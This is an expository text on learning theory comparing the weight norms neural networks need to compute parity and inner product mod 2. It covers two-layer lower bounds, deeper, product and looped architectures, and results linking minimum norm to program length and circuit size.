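The bits of $y$ determine which bits of $x$ to count. For each fixed $y$, the function is the parity of a subset of the bits of $x$, and the $2^n$ possible values of $y$ give all $2^n$ parities on $n$ bits. Each parity has an R-norm of at most about $2.5n$. A program can compute all of them by checking $y_i$ before it counts $x_i$. The hidden units of a two-layer network can only add multiples of $x_i$ and $y_i$ together, and with this restriction the function requires an R-norm exponential in $n$.

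### Splitting a threshold into rectangles

As with parity, the R-norm is at least about $1/c$ if no ReLU unit with an input weight vector of length 1 has a correlation above $c$ with the function. For inner product mod 2, $c$ is exponentially small.

Write the answers in a square table with a row for each $x$ and a column for each $y$, so that it has $N=2^n$ rows and $N$ columns. Every row is a different parity of $y$, and different parities are uncorrelated, so the rows are orthogonal vectors of length $\sqrt N$. Now choose any set $A$ of rows and any set $B$ of columns. The rows in $A$ add up to a vector of length $\sqrt{N|A|}$, and the sum of its entries in the columns of $B$ is at most that length times $\sqrt{|B|}$. Hence

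$$\Big|\sum_{x\in A,\;y\in B}\mathrm{IP}(x,y)\Big|\;\le\;\sqrt{N\,|A|\,|B|}.$$

This is Lindsey's lemma, which implies that the $+1$s and $-1$s nearly cancel in every large rectangle. With 100 pairs, in a rectangle made of half the rows and half the columns, the numbers of $+1$s and $-1$s differ by less than two quadrillionths of the total number of entries.

A threshold unit is 1 where $p\cdot x+q\cdot y>t$ and 0 elsewhere. If we sort the rows by $p\cdot x$ and the columns by $q\cdot y$, both in increasing order, every entry below or to the right of a 1 is also a 1. The 1s therefore form a staircase in the lower right corner of the table.

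We cut the staircase into rectangles by repeatedly dividing its rows into an upper and a lower half. If the 1s in the top row of the lower half begin at column $c$, then every entry of the lower half from column $c$ onwards is 1, and these entries form a rectangle. The remaining 1s of the lower half lie to the left of column $c$, and the 1s of the upper half lie in column $c$ or to its right. They form two smaller staircases, each with half as many rows, that have no column in common. After $n$ rounds, each staircase is a single row, and its 1s already form a rectangle.

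In each round the rectangles are equally tall and their widths add up to at most $N$. By Lindsey's lemma and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, each round contributes at most $N^{3/2}/\sqrt2$ to the sum of $\mathrm{IP}$ over the staircase, and the single rows at the end contribute at most $N^{3/2}$. For $n\ge4$ the total is at most $nN^{3/2}$. Dividing by the $N^2$ entries of the table gives a correlation of at most $n\,2^{-n/2}$, which is less than one in ten trillion for 100 pairs.

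A ReLU unit is a sum of threshold units with a total weight of at most $2\sqrt d=2\sqrt{2n}$, so its correlation is at most $2\sqrt{2n}\,n\,2^{-n/2}$. Constants and single bits have a correlation of exactly $2^{-n}$ in size, so the free linear term hardly helps. For $n\ge5$ the result is

$$\|\mathrm{IP}\|_{\mathcal R}\;\ge\;\frac{2^{n/2}}{2\sqrt2\,n^{3/2}},$$

or nearly 400 billion for 100 pairs. It holds for any number of hidden units. A network that fits the function only approximately, with a root-mean-square error of $1/2$, still needs about half this norm.

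The method comes from the study of threshold circuits, in which every unit, including the output, is a threshold. *Threshold Circuits of Bounded Depth* (Hajnal, Maass and colleagues, 1993) proved that a two-layer circuit for inner product mod 2 needs about $2^{n/2}$ gates if its weights are at most polynomial in $n$. For arbitrary weights in the first layer, the paper cut the staircase with a regular grid and obtained a bound of about $2^{n/3}$. *Constructive lower bounds on model complexity of shallow perceptron networks* (Kůrková, 2017) instead used repeated splitting to prove that, with threshold units and arbitrary input weights, the absolute values of the outer weights must add up to at least $2^{n/2}/n$. This theorem covers every table with entries $\pm1$ and orthogonal rows.

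### The norm up to a polynomial factor

The exponent $n/2$ is the right one. A single factor of the product depends only on $x_i+y_i$, which is $2$, $0$ or $-2$, and at these three values it equals $\sqrt2\cos\big(\tfrac\pi4(x_i+y_i-1)\big)$. A product of $n$ cosines is the average of $\cos(\pm\theta_1\pm\dots\pm\theta_n)$ over all choices of signs, so

$$\mathrm{IP}(x,y)=2^{n/2}\;\underset{\varepsilon\in\{\pm1\}^n}{\text{average}}\;\cos\Big(\frac\pi4\sum_i\varepsilon_i(x_i+y_i-1)\Big).$$

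Each cosine is a ridge function. For even $n$, its values on the inputs cycle through $1, 0, -1, 0$, and joining them with straight lines gives a zigzag with at most $n$ kinks. Each kink adds $\sqrt{2n}$ to the zigzag's R-norm. The R-norm of inner product mod 2 is therefore at most $\sqrt2\,n^{3/2}\,2^{n/2}$, or $1.6\times10^{18}$ for 100 pairs.

Cosines also give a better lower bound than rectangles do. The correlation of $\mathrm{IP}$ with the cosine of a weighted sum is at most a product over the pairs, in which each pair contributes a factor

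$$\tfrac12\sqrt{\cos^2(t(u_i-v_i))+\sin^2(t(u_i+v_i))}\;\le\;\frac1{\sqrt2},$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the weights on $x_i$ and $y_i$ and $t$ is the frequency. No cosine therefore has a correlation above $2^{-n/2}$, and for a weight vector of length 1 the correlation is also at most $2^{-n}e^{t^2}$, which is much smaller at low frequencies. Writing a ReLU unit as an integral of cosines, as in the calculation of the exact norm of parity, then gives a norm of at least about $1.8\sqrt n\,2^{n/2}$ for large $n$. For 100 pairs it is about $2\times10^{16}$. The upper and lower bounds now differ by a factor of about $0.8n$.

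### Compared with parity

Here are four functions of 200 bits, with program lengths again up to an additive constant.

| Function of 200 bits | Program length $K$, in bits | R-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Full parity | a constant | 499 |
| Inner product mod 2 | a constant | between $2\times10^{16}$ and $1.6\times10^{18}$ |
| A list of $10^{15}$ arbitrary passwords | $1.5\times10^{17}$ | at most $1.4\times10^{16}$ |
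| Random function | about $2^{200}$ | at least $6\times10^{24}$ |

The third function is $-1$ on a quadrillion arbitrary strings and $+1$ on all others. Each of those strings takes one ReLU unit, which adds $\sqrt{200}$ to the norm. A norm-based prior therefore gives this patternless function a higher probability than it gives a function with a one-line program.

Inner product mod 2 has a short program but an R-norm of order $2^{d/4}$, where $d$ is the number of bits, so no polynomial in $d$ and $K$ can bound the R-norm of every function with a short program. Parity alone would not rule out such a bound, because its R-norm is only about $2.5d$. The distinction matters because theorists often ignore polynomial factors.

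The inputs here are corners of a cube, at least a distance of 2 apart, and some function with a slope of at most 1 passes through all the required values. So the exponential norm doesn't come from inputs that lie close together, either. Close inputs do matter for a function on the unit interval that alternates a million times, which needs a large norm because it is steep.

Programs of constant length can compute functions with even larger norms if running time does not matter. A program can go through all tables of $2^d$ answers in order and stop at the first one whose correlation with every threshold unit is below $1.2\,d\,2^{-d/2}$. For large $d$ such a table exists, because nearly every random table meets this condition. The R-norm of the table it finds is at least $2^{d/2}$ up to a polynomial factor, which is close to the maximum for any function, but the search takes doubly exponential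 time. Inner product mod 2 is a fairer example because its program reads each bit once.

### One more hidden layer

A network with two hidden layers computes the function with $2n$ units. In the first layer, one unit per pair computes the AND:

$$h_i=\Big[-\frac{x_i+y_i}2\Big]_+ ,$$

which is 1 if both bits are ones and 0 otherwise. The second layer applies the sawtooth to the count $s=h_1+\dots+h_n$:

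$$1-2[s]_++4[s-1]_+-4[s-2]_++\dots$$

with $n$ units, the last of which has its threshold at $s=n-1$.

When the layers are rescaled to balance them, the squared weights of this network add up to about $6n^{4/3}$, or 2,800 for 100 pairs. In a two-layer network, the smallest sum of squares is twice the R-norm, so it is at least $4\times10^{16}$. This network's sum is smaller entirely because its first hidden layer computes the $n$ products, which a weighted sum cannot do.

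Hajnal and colleagues had already pointed out that polynomial-size three-layer threshold circuits compute inner product mod 2, and Kůrková gives a network with two hidden layers of $n$ threshold units each.

### Many units or large weights

A network with an exponential norm has either very many units or very large weights, but the norm alone doesn't determine which. Most depth separations, which are theorems about the benefit of depth, concern the number of units instead, and many hold only if the weights stay below some limit.

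The theorem of Hajnal and colleagues bounds the number of gates, provided that the weights are polynomial. It is still an open problem whether a polynomial number of threshold gates in two layers could compute inner product mod 2 with arbitrary weights in both layers. The norm bound needs no such limit on the weights, because a large outer weight adds to the norm just as many small ones do.

When depth and weights are both unlimited, the known bounds on the number of units are low. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) puts them at about $n$ for threshold units and $n/\log n$ for ReLUs. It also constructs a network of only about $\sqrt{n\log n}$ smooth sigmoid units that computes inner product mod 2, with depth that grows with $n$.

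The contrast between parity and inner product mod 2 appeared in machine learning in 2013, in work on restricted Boltzmann machines. These are probability models with one layer of hidden units, and the log-probability they assign to an input is, up to a constant, the output of a two-layer network. *On the Representational Efficiency of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, by Martens, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, showed that these networks can efficiently compute any function of the number of ones in the input, including parity. It also used the circuit bound to prove that inner product mod 2 needs exponentially many hidden units if the weights are at most exponentially large.

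In *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) studied a function that doesn't involve parity. It takes $m$ groups of $m^2$ pairs of bits and outputs "yes" if every group contains a pair of two ones. A short nested loop of ANDs and ORs computes it. Changing a zero to a one never changes the output from "yes" to "no", so the function doesn't alternate as parity does. They proved that to compute it, a two-layer ReLU network with bounded weights, whose output stays at least a fixed distance from zero, needs a number of units exponential in $m$, the cube root of the number of pairs.

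Their proof relies on the sign-rank of the table of answers, which is the lowest rank of any real matrix whose entries have the same signs as the table's. Alexander Razborov and Alexander Sherstov had proved that this function's sign-rank is exponential in $m$. A ReLU unit with small integer weights gives a matrix of low rank, because $p\cdot x$ takes only a few values. A network with few such units therefore has low sign-rank.

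The theorem bounds the number of units when the weights are bounded, but it also leads to a bound on the norm. Given a network with R-norm $B\ge1$, one can randomly sample roughly $d^2B^2$ units and round their weights to multiples of about $1/(dB)$ without changing the sign of any output. The sign-rank is then at most $B^3$ times a polynomial in $d$, so $B$ must be exponential in $m$.

Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, moved inner product mod 2 from the corners of a cube to small regions inside the unit ball, far enough apart that the target's slope stays bounded as $n$ grows. A two-layer network with weights of size at most $C$ needs a width of at least $\exp(\Omega(n))/\mathrm{poly}(C)$ for a mean squared error below $1/400$, so either its width or its weights must be exponential in $n$. A three-layer ReLU network of width $2n$ computes the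 target exactly.

The circuit bound applies to networks that are right on every input, and Safran, Reichman and Valiant needed one for networks that are right on most. They therefore showed how to turn the second kind into the first. With bits written as 0 and 1, additions modulo 2 and random strings $x'$ and $y'$,

$$x\cdot y=(x+x')\cdot(y+y')+x'\cdot y'+(x+x')\cdot y'+x'\cdot(y+y').$$

This replaces a particular input with a longer, random-looking one that has the same answer. After more padding and shuffling, the new input is close enough to a typical one that averaging the network's output over many random choices gives the right answer for every $x$ and $y$. These steps all fit into the input weights, so the network still has two layers.

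Two well-known depth separations use other functions. Amit Daniely's 2017 result concerns a function of the inner product of two vectors on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. According to *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024), a two-layer network with weights of at most $2^d$ needs a width of $2^{\Omega(d\log d)}$ to approximate this function, while a three-layer network can do so with polynomial width and weights. This is a bound on width under a limit on the weights.

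Matus Telgarsky's construction repeatedly composes a sawtooth function with itself, which doubles the number of teeth each time and makes the resulting function exponentially steep. A network of constant width with on the order of $k^2$ layers can compute this function, but a network with on the order of $k$ layers needs about $2^k$ units or more, whatever its weights.

*Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) extends the comparison of width to every fixed depth. For each $k\ge2$, there is a function that a ReLU network with $k+1$ layers computes with a width of order $d^4$, but that a $k$-layer network cannot approximate well, whatever its weights, unless its width is close to $2^d$. The construction places the inputs exponentially far from the origin. For $k\ge4$, a version with inputs at a polynomial distance would settle long-standing open problems about threshold circuits.

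### Learning with two layers and with three

For inner product mod 2, a minimum-norm interpolant keeps memorising for far longer than it does for parity. One password unit per example fits $10^{13}$ examples on 100 pairs with a norm of at most $1.4\times10^{14}$. A two-layer network with a norm this small has a correlation of less than 1% with the function, so the interpolant's root-mean-square error is still at least 0.99 after $10^{13}$ examples. A learner with a description-length prior needs no more examples than it does for a parity program of the same length, about 1,400 for 200 bits.

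Parkinson and colleagues asked whether an extra layer removes this difficulty for learners that minimise the norm. They first turned bounds on width into bounds on the norm. A random sample of slightly more than $3R^2/\varepsilon^2$ units from a two-layer network of representation cost $R$ is enough to approximate the network to within $\varepsilon$. So if every good two-layer approximation of a function needs exponential width, every such approximation must also have an exponential norm. For Daniely's function, the two-layer cost is $2^{\Omega(d\log d)}$ even with unlimited width, but the three-layer cost is polynomial.

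They cautioned against comparing the two weight norms directly, because each depends on how one adds up the weights of different layers. The number of examples needed to learn the function gives a common scale. Their target is a sawtooth with $3d$ cycles, applied to the scaled inner product of two random unit vectors, which makes it a continuous relative of inner product mod 2.

The two-layer learner in their theorem minimises some combination of training error and norm. Even if it uses knowledge of the true function to choose the best trade-off, its expected squared error is at least 0.0001 unless it sees a number of examples exponential in $d$. The cause is again memorisation, since fitting $m$ separate points takes a norm that grows only slightly faster than $m$. The three-layer learner reaches squared error $\varepsilon$ with on the order of $d^{15}/\varepsilon^2$ examples, and Parkinson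 and colleagues expect fewer would be enough.

The converse fails, because if a two-layer learner of this kind needs only polynomially many examples for some function on the same inputs, so does a three-layer one. A layer can pass on its input unchanged, since $z=[z]_+-[-z]_+$, so a two-layer network with a small norm becomes a three-layer network whose norm is not much larger. In high dimensions, the guaranteed number of examples rises to roughly the sixth power of the two-layer number, so the theorem allows a three-layer learner to need many more examples, though never exponentially more. Both theorems describe networks with the best norm, and neither shows that gradient descent finds them.

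Other recent work shows that the benefit of depth depends on the norm used. *A Class of Random-Kernel Network Models* (2025) proves a separation in norm for networks built from random features. Its target is a function that is steep along a single line. The norm of a shallow network must grow in proportion to the steepness, and the number of samples grows with the square of the steepness.

*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) uses the path norm, which multiplies the absolute weights along each path from input to output and adds up the products. It proves that for ReLU functions of one variable, extra layers lower this norm by at most a constant factor, however many are added. A deep network with a small path norm therefore can't oscillate fast along any line. The paper concludes that many depth separations, in particular those that use high frequencies, depend on each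 layer magnifying the scale of the one before.

The exponential gap for inner product mod 2 does not depend on such magnification. The three-layer network above has path norm of order $n^2$, while a two-layer network needs at least $2^{n/2}$, up to a polynomial factor.

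## Deep, product and looped networks: when the price of parity falls

With one more layer, a network can compute inner product mod 2 with a small weight norm, and the weight norm needed for parity depends just as much on the architecture. For parity on 1,024 bits, the smallest weight norm is about $10^{311}$ in one kind of two-layer network and less than 10 in a network that reuses the same few weights for every bit.

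### Ternary weights and OR-of-AND formulas

Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, studied two-layer ReLU networks whose input weights can only be $-1$, $0$ or $+1$. The bits are 0 or 1 here, and each hidden unit has a bias of 1 minus the number of its $+1$ weights. A unit with weight $+1$ on $b_1$ and $-1$ on $b_2$, for example, computes $[b_1-b_2]_+$, which is 1 only if $b_1=1$ and $b_2=0$. Each unit is thus an AND of bits and negated bits. The network answers "yes" if at least one of the units it uses is on, so it computes an OR of ANDs. (A single switch can reverse the final answer.)

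Logicians call such a formula a disjunctive normal form. Each non-zero input weight corresponds to one bit or negated bit in the formula. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) therefore measures a function's complexity by the length of its shortest such formula, which equals the smallest possible sum of squared input weights. In this architecture the norm is exactly a description length, but the description language has no loops or "exclusive or".

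Parity needs a very long formula in that language. If an AND left out a relevant bit, flipping that bit would reverse the parity without changing the AND, so the AND would be on for some input with an even number of ones. Each AND must therefore mention all $k$ relevant bits, and it then matches only one setting of them. The formula needs one AND for each of the $2^{k-1}$ settings with an odd number of ones, so its length is $k\,2^{k-1}$. That is 32 for four bits and 5,120 for ten. Reversing the answer doesn't help, because just as many settings have an even number of ones.

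The ternary network has to be so large because its input weights determine the threshold and its outer weights all have the same sign, so one unit can't correct another. The ternary weights themselves are not the cause, since a sawtooth network also needs only input weights of $+1$, and ten units are enough for ten bits, even without a free linear term. But the sawtooth needs units with the same input weights and different thresholds, and outer weights of both signs.

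Gradient descent doesn't work directly on discrete weights, so Mingard trained these networks by a random search that accepts or rejects weight changes based on the error and the norm. On functions of seven bits, penalising the norm improved accuracy on unseen inputs for parities of up to four bits. For the parity of four bits, the search found exactly the eight ANDs of the shortest formula. For the parity of all seven bits, accuracy on unseen inputs fell as the number of examples grew.

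More data can hurt a learner that picks the shortest formula. The formula for seven-bit parity has 64 ANDs and a length of 448. Suppose the learner knows the answers for 127 of the 128 inputs. If the missing input has an odd number of ones, calling it even removes one AND and reduces the length to 441. If it has an even number of ones, calling it odd lets the ANDs of its seven neighbours each drop one bit, which also gives 441. The shortest formula that fits the data is therefore always wrong about the missing input.

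Networks with ordinary weights can also come to resemble formulas. Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022), in *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, trained two-layer networks on ORs of ANDs in which each bit appears at most once. Gradient methods converged to compact networks whose units matched the ANDs, although many other networks would have fitted the data perfectly.

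### A tree of two-bit XORs

A deep network can compute parity in stages, taking the parity of each pair of bits, then of each pair of results, and so on. The parity of two bits is their exclusive or (XOR), which the two-unit network $|u+v|-1$ computes for values $\pm1$. If $d$ is a power of two, the stages form a tree with $\log_2d$ levels and $d-1$ of these two-unit networks.

With all weights equal to $\pm1$, the squares add up to $6(d-1)$. This is slightly more than the smallest sum of squares in a two-layer network, which is twice the R-norm, or about $5d$. But the layers don't all need weights of the same size. As with two layers, one can rescale the layers against each other without changing the function, provided the biases change to match. The bottom of the tree has many gates and the top has few, so it pays to shrink the weights at the bottom and enlarge them at the top. In the best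 arrangement every layer has the same sum of squares, and the total is at most

$$4\sqrt d\,(\log_2d+1).$$

For 1,024 bits the total is 1,241, compared with 5,130 for two layers. (Biases don't count here, as before, but they would add less than 10.)

Part of this reduction is not specific to parity, because multiplying by a large factor takes a smaller sum of squared weights in a deep network. Multiplying a positive number by 1,024 has a norm of 2,048 with two layers and about 39 with eleven, since each of the eleven layers only has to multiply by 1.88. Whether depth lowers the norm of parity also depends on which norm is used. The path norm doesn't shrink with depth in this way, and the tree's path norm is $d^2$, or about a million for 1,024 bits, while the two-layer network with the smallest R-norm has a path norm of about 82,000.

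Learning the tree is a separate problem. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz analysed a method that learns trees of two-input gates layer by layer. It requires every gate's output to correlate more strongly with the final answer than a constant does. With fair bits, every XOR gate below the top of the tree has zero correlation with the answer. If the bits are independent with mean $\mu$, a gate that covers $m$ of the $d$ bits has correlation $\mu^{d-m}$, compared with $\mu^d$ for a constant. The gate then carries some signal, but it is tiny for large $d$ unless $\mu$ is close to $1$ or $-1$.

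### Units that take powers or products

The price also changes if the hidden units can multiply. Squaring is enough for two bits, since

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14\big((x_1+x_2)^2-(x_1-x_2)^2\big).$$

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, extended this to $k$-sparse parity with units that raise their weighted sum to the power $k$. The expansion of $(u\cdot x)^k$ contains the product of the $k$ relevant bits, with coefficient $k!$ times the product of their weights, and every other term has zero correlation with the parity. For a weight vector of fixed length, this coefficient is largest when the relevant weights all have the same size and the irrelevant ones are zero.

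Morwani and colleagues expressed this as a margin. Their networks have two outputs, one for each answer, and the margin is the lead of the correct output on the least confident input when the network has norm 1. The norm takes the Euclidean length of each unit's weights, raises it to the power $k+1$, adds up the results and takes the $(k+1)$th root. They chose that power because doubling all of a unit's weights multiplies its output by $2^{k+1}$. With at least $2^{k-1}$ units, the largest possible margin is

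$$k!\,\sqrt{2(k+1)^{-(k+1)}} .$$

It is reached when each unit's length is divided equally among $k$ input weights and the output weights, which together count as one part, so that each part has size $1/\sqrt{k+1}$. The product of these $k+1$ parts is $(k+1)^{-(k+1)/2}$. The factor $k!$ comes from the expansion, and the factor $\sqrt2$ comes from the two outputs.

The formula does not depend on the total number of bits, and neither does the R-norm of a sparse parity. As in the ReLU network with the smallest R-norm, each unit's weights on the relevant bits are equal in size, and the parity of their signs gives the sign of the unit's output. Morwani and colleagues trained a network with fourth-power activations on ten bits, four of them relevant. With a small penalty on this norm, gradient descent approached the predicted margin of 0.61, and the strongest units had the predicted weights.

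The margin is 0.54 for two bits and 9.6 for ten, but the hidden units also change with $k$, so the larger margin doesn't mean that larger parities are easier. Whoever designs the network has to know or guess $k$, which means that part of the function's description is in the activation rather than the weights. If the activation's power is lower than $k$, no term in the expansion contains all $k$ bits, and every network of such units has zero correlation with the parity, however large its weights.

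A unit that multiplies its inputs goes further in the same direction. For bits $b_i$ equal to 0 or 1, a single unit of the form

$$\prod_i(1-2w_ib_i)$$

computes the parity of the set $S$ if $w_i=1$ for the bits in $S$ and $w_i=0$ for the rest. The squared weights then add up to $k$.

Product units alone don't make parity learnable by gradient descent. With fair bits, the statistical-query limit still applies, because it holds for any learner that sees only noisy averages. Larue, Dufrène and colleagues therefore also changed the data in *Learning High-Dimensional Parity Functions with Product Networks using Gradient Descent* (ICML 2026). In their training data, each of the $N$ bits is 1 with probability at most $1/N$. At exactly $1/N$, about 37% of long inputs contain exactly one 1, and the label of such an input reveals whether that bit belongs to $S$. In the $\pm1$ notation, each bit has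 mean $1-2/N$, so even the parity of all $N$ bits has a mean of about 0.14 instead of 0. They proved that gradient descent converges under suitable conditions, and in their experiments it learned parities with up to 100,000 inputs. Because these results combine a matching architecture with favourable data, they don't show what the architecture does alone.

### One bit of state in a loop

All the networks so far have separate weights for each input bit, while a program for parity uses one instruction for all of them. A looped network can do that too. Let it read the bits one at a time and store a single number $s$, which starts at 0 and records the parity so far. At each step it makes the update

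$$s\;\leftarrow\;[s+b]_+-2\,[s+b-1]_+ .$$

If $s$ and $b$ are both 1, the result is $2-2=0$. If only one of them is 1, the result is 1, and if both are 0, the result is 0. The update has four input weights of 1 and outer weights of $1$ and $-2$, so their squares add up to 9, or to $6\sqrt2\approx8.5$ after rebalancing. The network applies the same six weights to every bit, so the weight norm doesn't depend on the string's length.

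| Network for full parity | Sum of squared weights for $d$ bits | For 1,024 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ternary OR of ANDs | $d\,2^{d-1}$ | about $10^{311}$ |
| Two-layer ReLU | about $5d$ | 5,130 |
| Tree of XORs | at most $4\sqrt d\,(\log_2d+1)$ | 1,241 |
| One product unit | $d$ | 1,024 |
| Loop with one bit of state | $6\sqrt2$ | 8.5 |

Inner product mod 2 also has a constant weight norm in a looped network that reads one pair of bits at a time, because the network only has to compute the AND of each pair before updating its state.

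### Program length in a looped network

*Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, May 2026) proved that, for any output, a looped network's smallest norm matches program length up to a logarithmic factor. The November version, whose title begins with "Minimum", determined that factor exactly.

The November version uses a looped transformer. A transformer stores a vector for every position in a text. A block of weights lets each position copy information from other positions, which is called attention, and then applies a small ReLU network at every position. A looped transformer runs the same block repeatedly, and this one also adds a blank position at the end on each pass. All weights are multiples of a fixed step $\delta$, and the numbers in the computation also have constant precision.

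Such a network can imitate a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, which moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each position acts as one cell of the tape. Attention copies the contents of the neighbouring cells and the machine's current state. For each combination of state and symbol, four ReLU units detect it and trigger the right action. The number of weights therefore depends on the machine's rules but not on the length of the input. A machine for parity needs only two working states, "even so far" and "odd so far", so parity has a constant norm here too.

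**From a program to a network.** A looped network can imitate a universal machine with a fixed number of weights, but the program still has to be written onto the tape. In the May version, Musat added one weight per program bit, positive for a one and negative for a zero, and a switch that turns these weights on only in the first pass. The number of non-zero weights is then at most $K$ plus a constant.

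**From a network to a program.** A network can be written as a program consisting of a routine that runs it, followed by a list of the layer, starting point, end point and value of every non-zero weight. For each of the $N$ non-zero weights, the layer, starting point and end point take about $\log_2N$ bits each, and the value takes a constant number of bits. The program's length is therefore of order $N\log_2N$ bits, so $K$ is at most of that order.

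The two arguments leave a factor-of-$\log N$ gap because using one weight per program bit is wasteful. A weight's position also carries information. For example, a permutation of $N$ objects takes about $N\log_2N$ bits to specify, but a matrix can store it with $N$ non-zero entries, one in each row and column.

The November version encodes every program as a square table of zeros and ones in which ones are rare, and uses this table as a weight matrix. The network reads the matrix entry by entry and writes what it reads onto the tape. A fixed interpreter then decodes the program and runs it. A million-bit program fits into a table of 10,000 rows and columns with about 86,000 ones, so each 1 encodes more than 11 bits on average. The circuit that reads the table needs weights in proportion to the number of rows, but for long programs one can choose a table that makes their number negligible.

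In the other direction, the order in which a program lists the weights doesn't matter. Removing this redundancy shortens the description of a network to about $N\log_2N$ bits, with a leading factor of 1. The two bounds now agree, and the smallest norm satisfies

$$\min\|\theta\|^2\;\sim\;\delta^2\,\frac{K}{\log_2K}\qquad\text{as }K\to\infty ,$$

where $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1.

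### Why the theorem needs loops and fixed precision

No such theorem can hold without shared weights, because parity is a counterexample. A network with separate weights for each input needs at least one non-zero weight per relevant bit. With a fixed step $\delta$, the norm of full parity is then at least $\delta^2d$, while $K$ stays constant. The XOR tree got below order $d$ by shrinking the weights at the bottom, which a fixed step doesn't allow. More generally, a short program may run for a very long time, and a network without a loop needs separate weights for every stage of the computation.

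Fixed precision matters for the other direction, from networks to programs, because without it a single small weight can store a program of any length. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1995 that networks with real weights of unlimited precision can solve problems that no program can solve, even when the size of the weights is bounded.

With a fixed step $\delta$, the exact form of the penalty hardly matters. If every weight has size at most $M$, as the May version assumes, each non-zero weight adds between $\delta^2$ and $M^2$ to the sum of squares and between $\delta$ and $M$ to the sum of absolute values. Both sums are therefore proportional to the number of non-zero weights, up to a constant factor.

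### What the theorem implies for parity

The theorem describes what happens as $K$ grows without bound, but full parity has a constant $K$ however long the input is. The theorem therefore gives no ratio between the norm of full parity and its program length. Building the network directly shows that the norm is constant. The theorem's constants include a universal machine and an interpreter, so they would dominate any estimate at this scale.

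The theorem does apply to families of functions whose programs get longer. A typical parity of half the bits and a majority vote with random signs both need programs of about $d$ bits, so their smallest norms in a looped transformer both grow as $\delta^2d/\log_2d$. In a two-layer network on 1,024 bits, the parity's R-norm is at least 20 times the majority's. The norm of full parity stays constant in the looped transformer, so the random-sign majority eventually has the larger norm as $d$ grows, whereas full parity has the larger R-norm.

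Ranking functions by $K/\log_2K$ is almost the same as ranking them by $K$, but a learner also has to weigh simplicity against error. The November version of Musat shows how to choose the strength of weight decay so that the logarithm does no harm. Let $B$ be the length in bits of the shortest two-part code for the data. Set

$$\lambda\sim\frac{\log_2B}{\delta^2} .$$

The function that minimises the error plus $\lambda$ times the norm then gives a code for which the ratio of length to $B$ tends to 1. A rough estimate of $B$ is enough, because $\log_2B$ is only about 20 for a million bits and 30 for a billion. In the limit, ordinary weight decay can thus achieve what Peter Shaw and colleagues sought with a description-length objective designed for transformers. But the result assumes that the learner finds the best network of any size, and that the program length of the best function grows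 without bound. The second assumption again excludes full parity.

### Solomonoff's prior and random weights

The May version made a stronger claim about weight decay. A penalty on squared weights corresponds to a probability distribution over weights that falls off exponentially with the norm. Musat added up the probabilities of all networks that print a given string and concluded that the total matches Solomonoff's prior, with a logarithmic factor in the exponent.

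The calculation fails because there are too many networks. The distribution gives each network with $N$ non-zero weights a probability proportional to about $2^{-N}$, but there are about $2^{N\log_2N}$ such networks. For $N=1{,}024$, their unnormalised probabilities add up to about $2^{10{,}240-1{,}024}=2^{9{,}216}$, and this total keeps growing with $N$. The sum over all networks is therefore infinite and cannot be normalised. The May proof treated the sum as a geometric series dominated by its first term.

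The November version has a partial negative result instead. It considers networks of growing size whose weights are independent draws from the same distribution, which may change with the size. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without bound, the probability that the norm stays below any given limit tends to 0. If that number stays bounded, the network almost certainly never halts or prints a symbol, because to do either it needs some coordinate of its state to have both a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero weight to the output. With ten million weights, of which 100 are non-zero on average, the probability that such a coordinate exists is at most 0.2%.

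This result rules out only independent draws from a single distribution in ever larger looped networks. It doesn't cover networks of a fixed size or weights that depend on one another. It also doesn't affect the theorem about the smallest norm, which concerns the best network rather than a typical one. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that random weights do favour simple functions in ordinary networks without loops.

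### Circuit size in residual networks

Most trained networks have many layers with separate weights, so a result about such networks is closer to practice. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026) compares a norm for residual networks (ResNets) with the size of circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to its input vector instead of replacing it.

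Jacot's norm is not the sum of squares. In its simplest form it is

$$\sum_i|\theta_i|\,\Big\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_i}\Big\| ,$$

which multiplies the size of each weight by how strongly the output responds to it. The reason for this choice is that it measures how many connections one can remove. Suppose one sets most of the weights to zero at random and enlarges the others so that each weight keeps its average value. If the norm is $R$, about $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ connections are enough to keep the error near $\varepsilon$. A digital circuit can then imitate the smaller network with about that many gates, apart from logarithmic factors. The rigorous proof uses a more complicated norm, because the simple form ignores how changes to several weights interact.

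For the opposite direction, Jacot turns circuits into residual networks. The gates handle only bits, so the network also has to interpolate smoothly between the values the circuit computes on a grid.

Converting a circuit to a network and back can increase its size. Suppose a function needs a circuit of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ gates for accuracy $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants and small corrections to the exponents, the corresponding network has norm $R=\varepsilon^{-2}$. Removing connections from this network leaves $R^2/\varepsilon^2=\varepsilon^{-6}$ connections, the square of the original number of gates. For an error of 0.1, a circuit of a thousand gates becomes a network with a norm of 100 and then a circuit of a million gates. Minimising the norm therefore guarantees a circuit whose number of gates is at most about the square of the smallest number possible.

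The paper focuses on functions whose circuits grow faster than $\varepsilon^{-2}$, a range Jacot calls "Harder than Monte Carlo". In this range, an average of many functions is about as easy to compute as the functions themselves, because one can estimate it from a random sample, using small, rough circuits for most of the sample and accurate ones for only a few. The set of functions with a given circuit complexity is therefore convex, up to a constant factor. Finding the smallest circuit is normally a search over separate designs, with no known method much better than brute force. Jacot hopes that convexity will let gradient descent find a good circuit, but the paper doesn't prove that training finds one.

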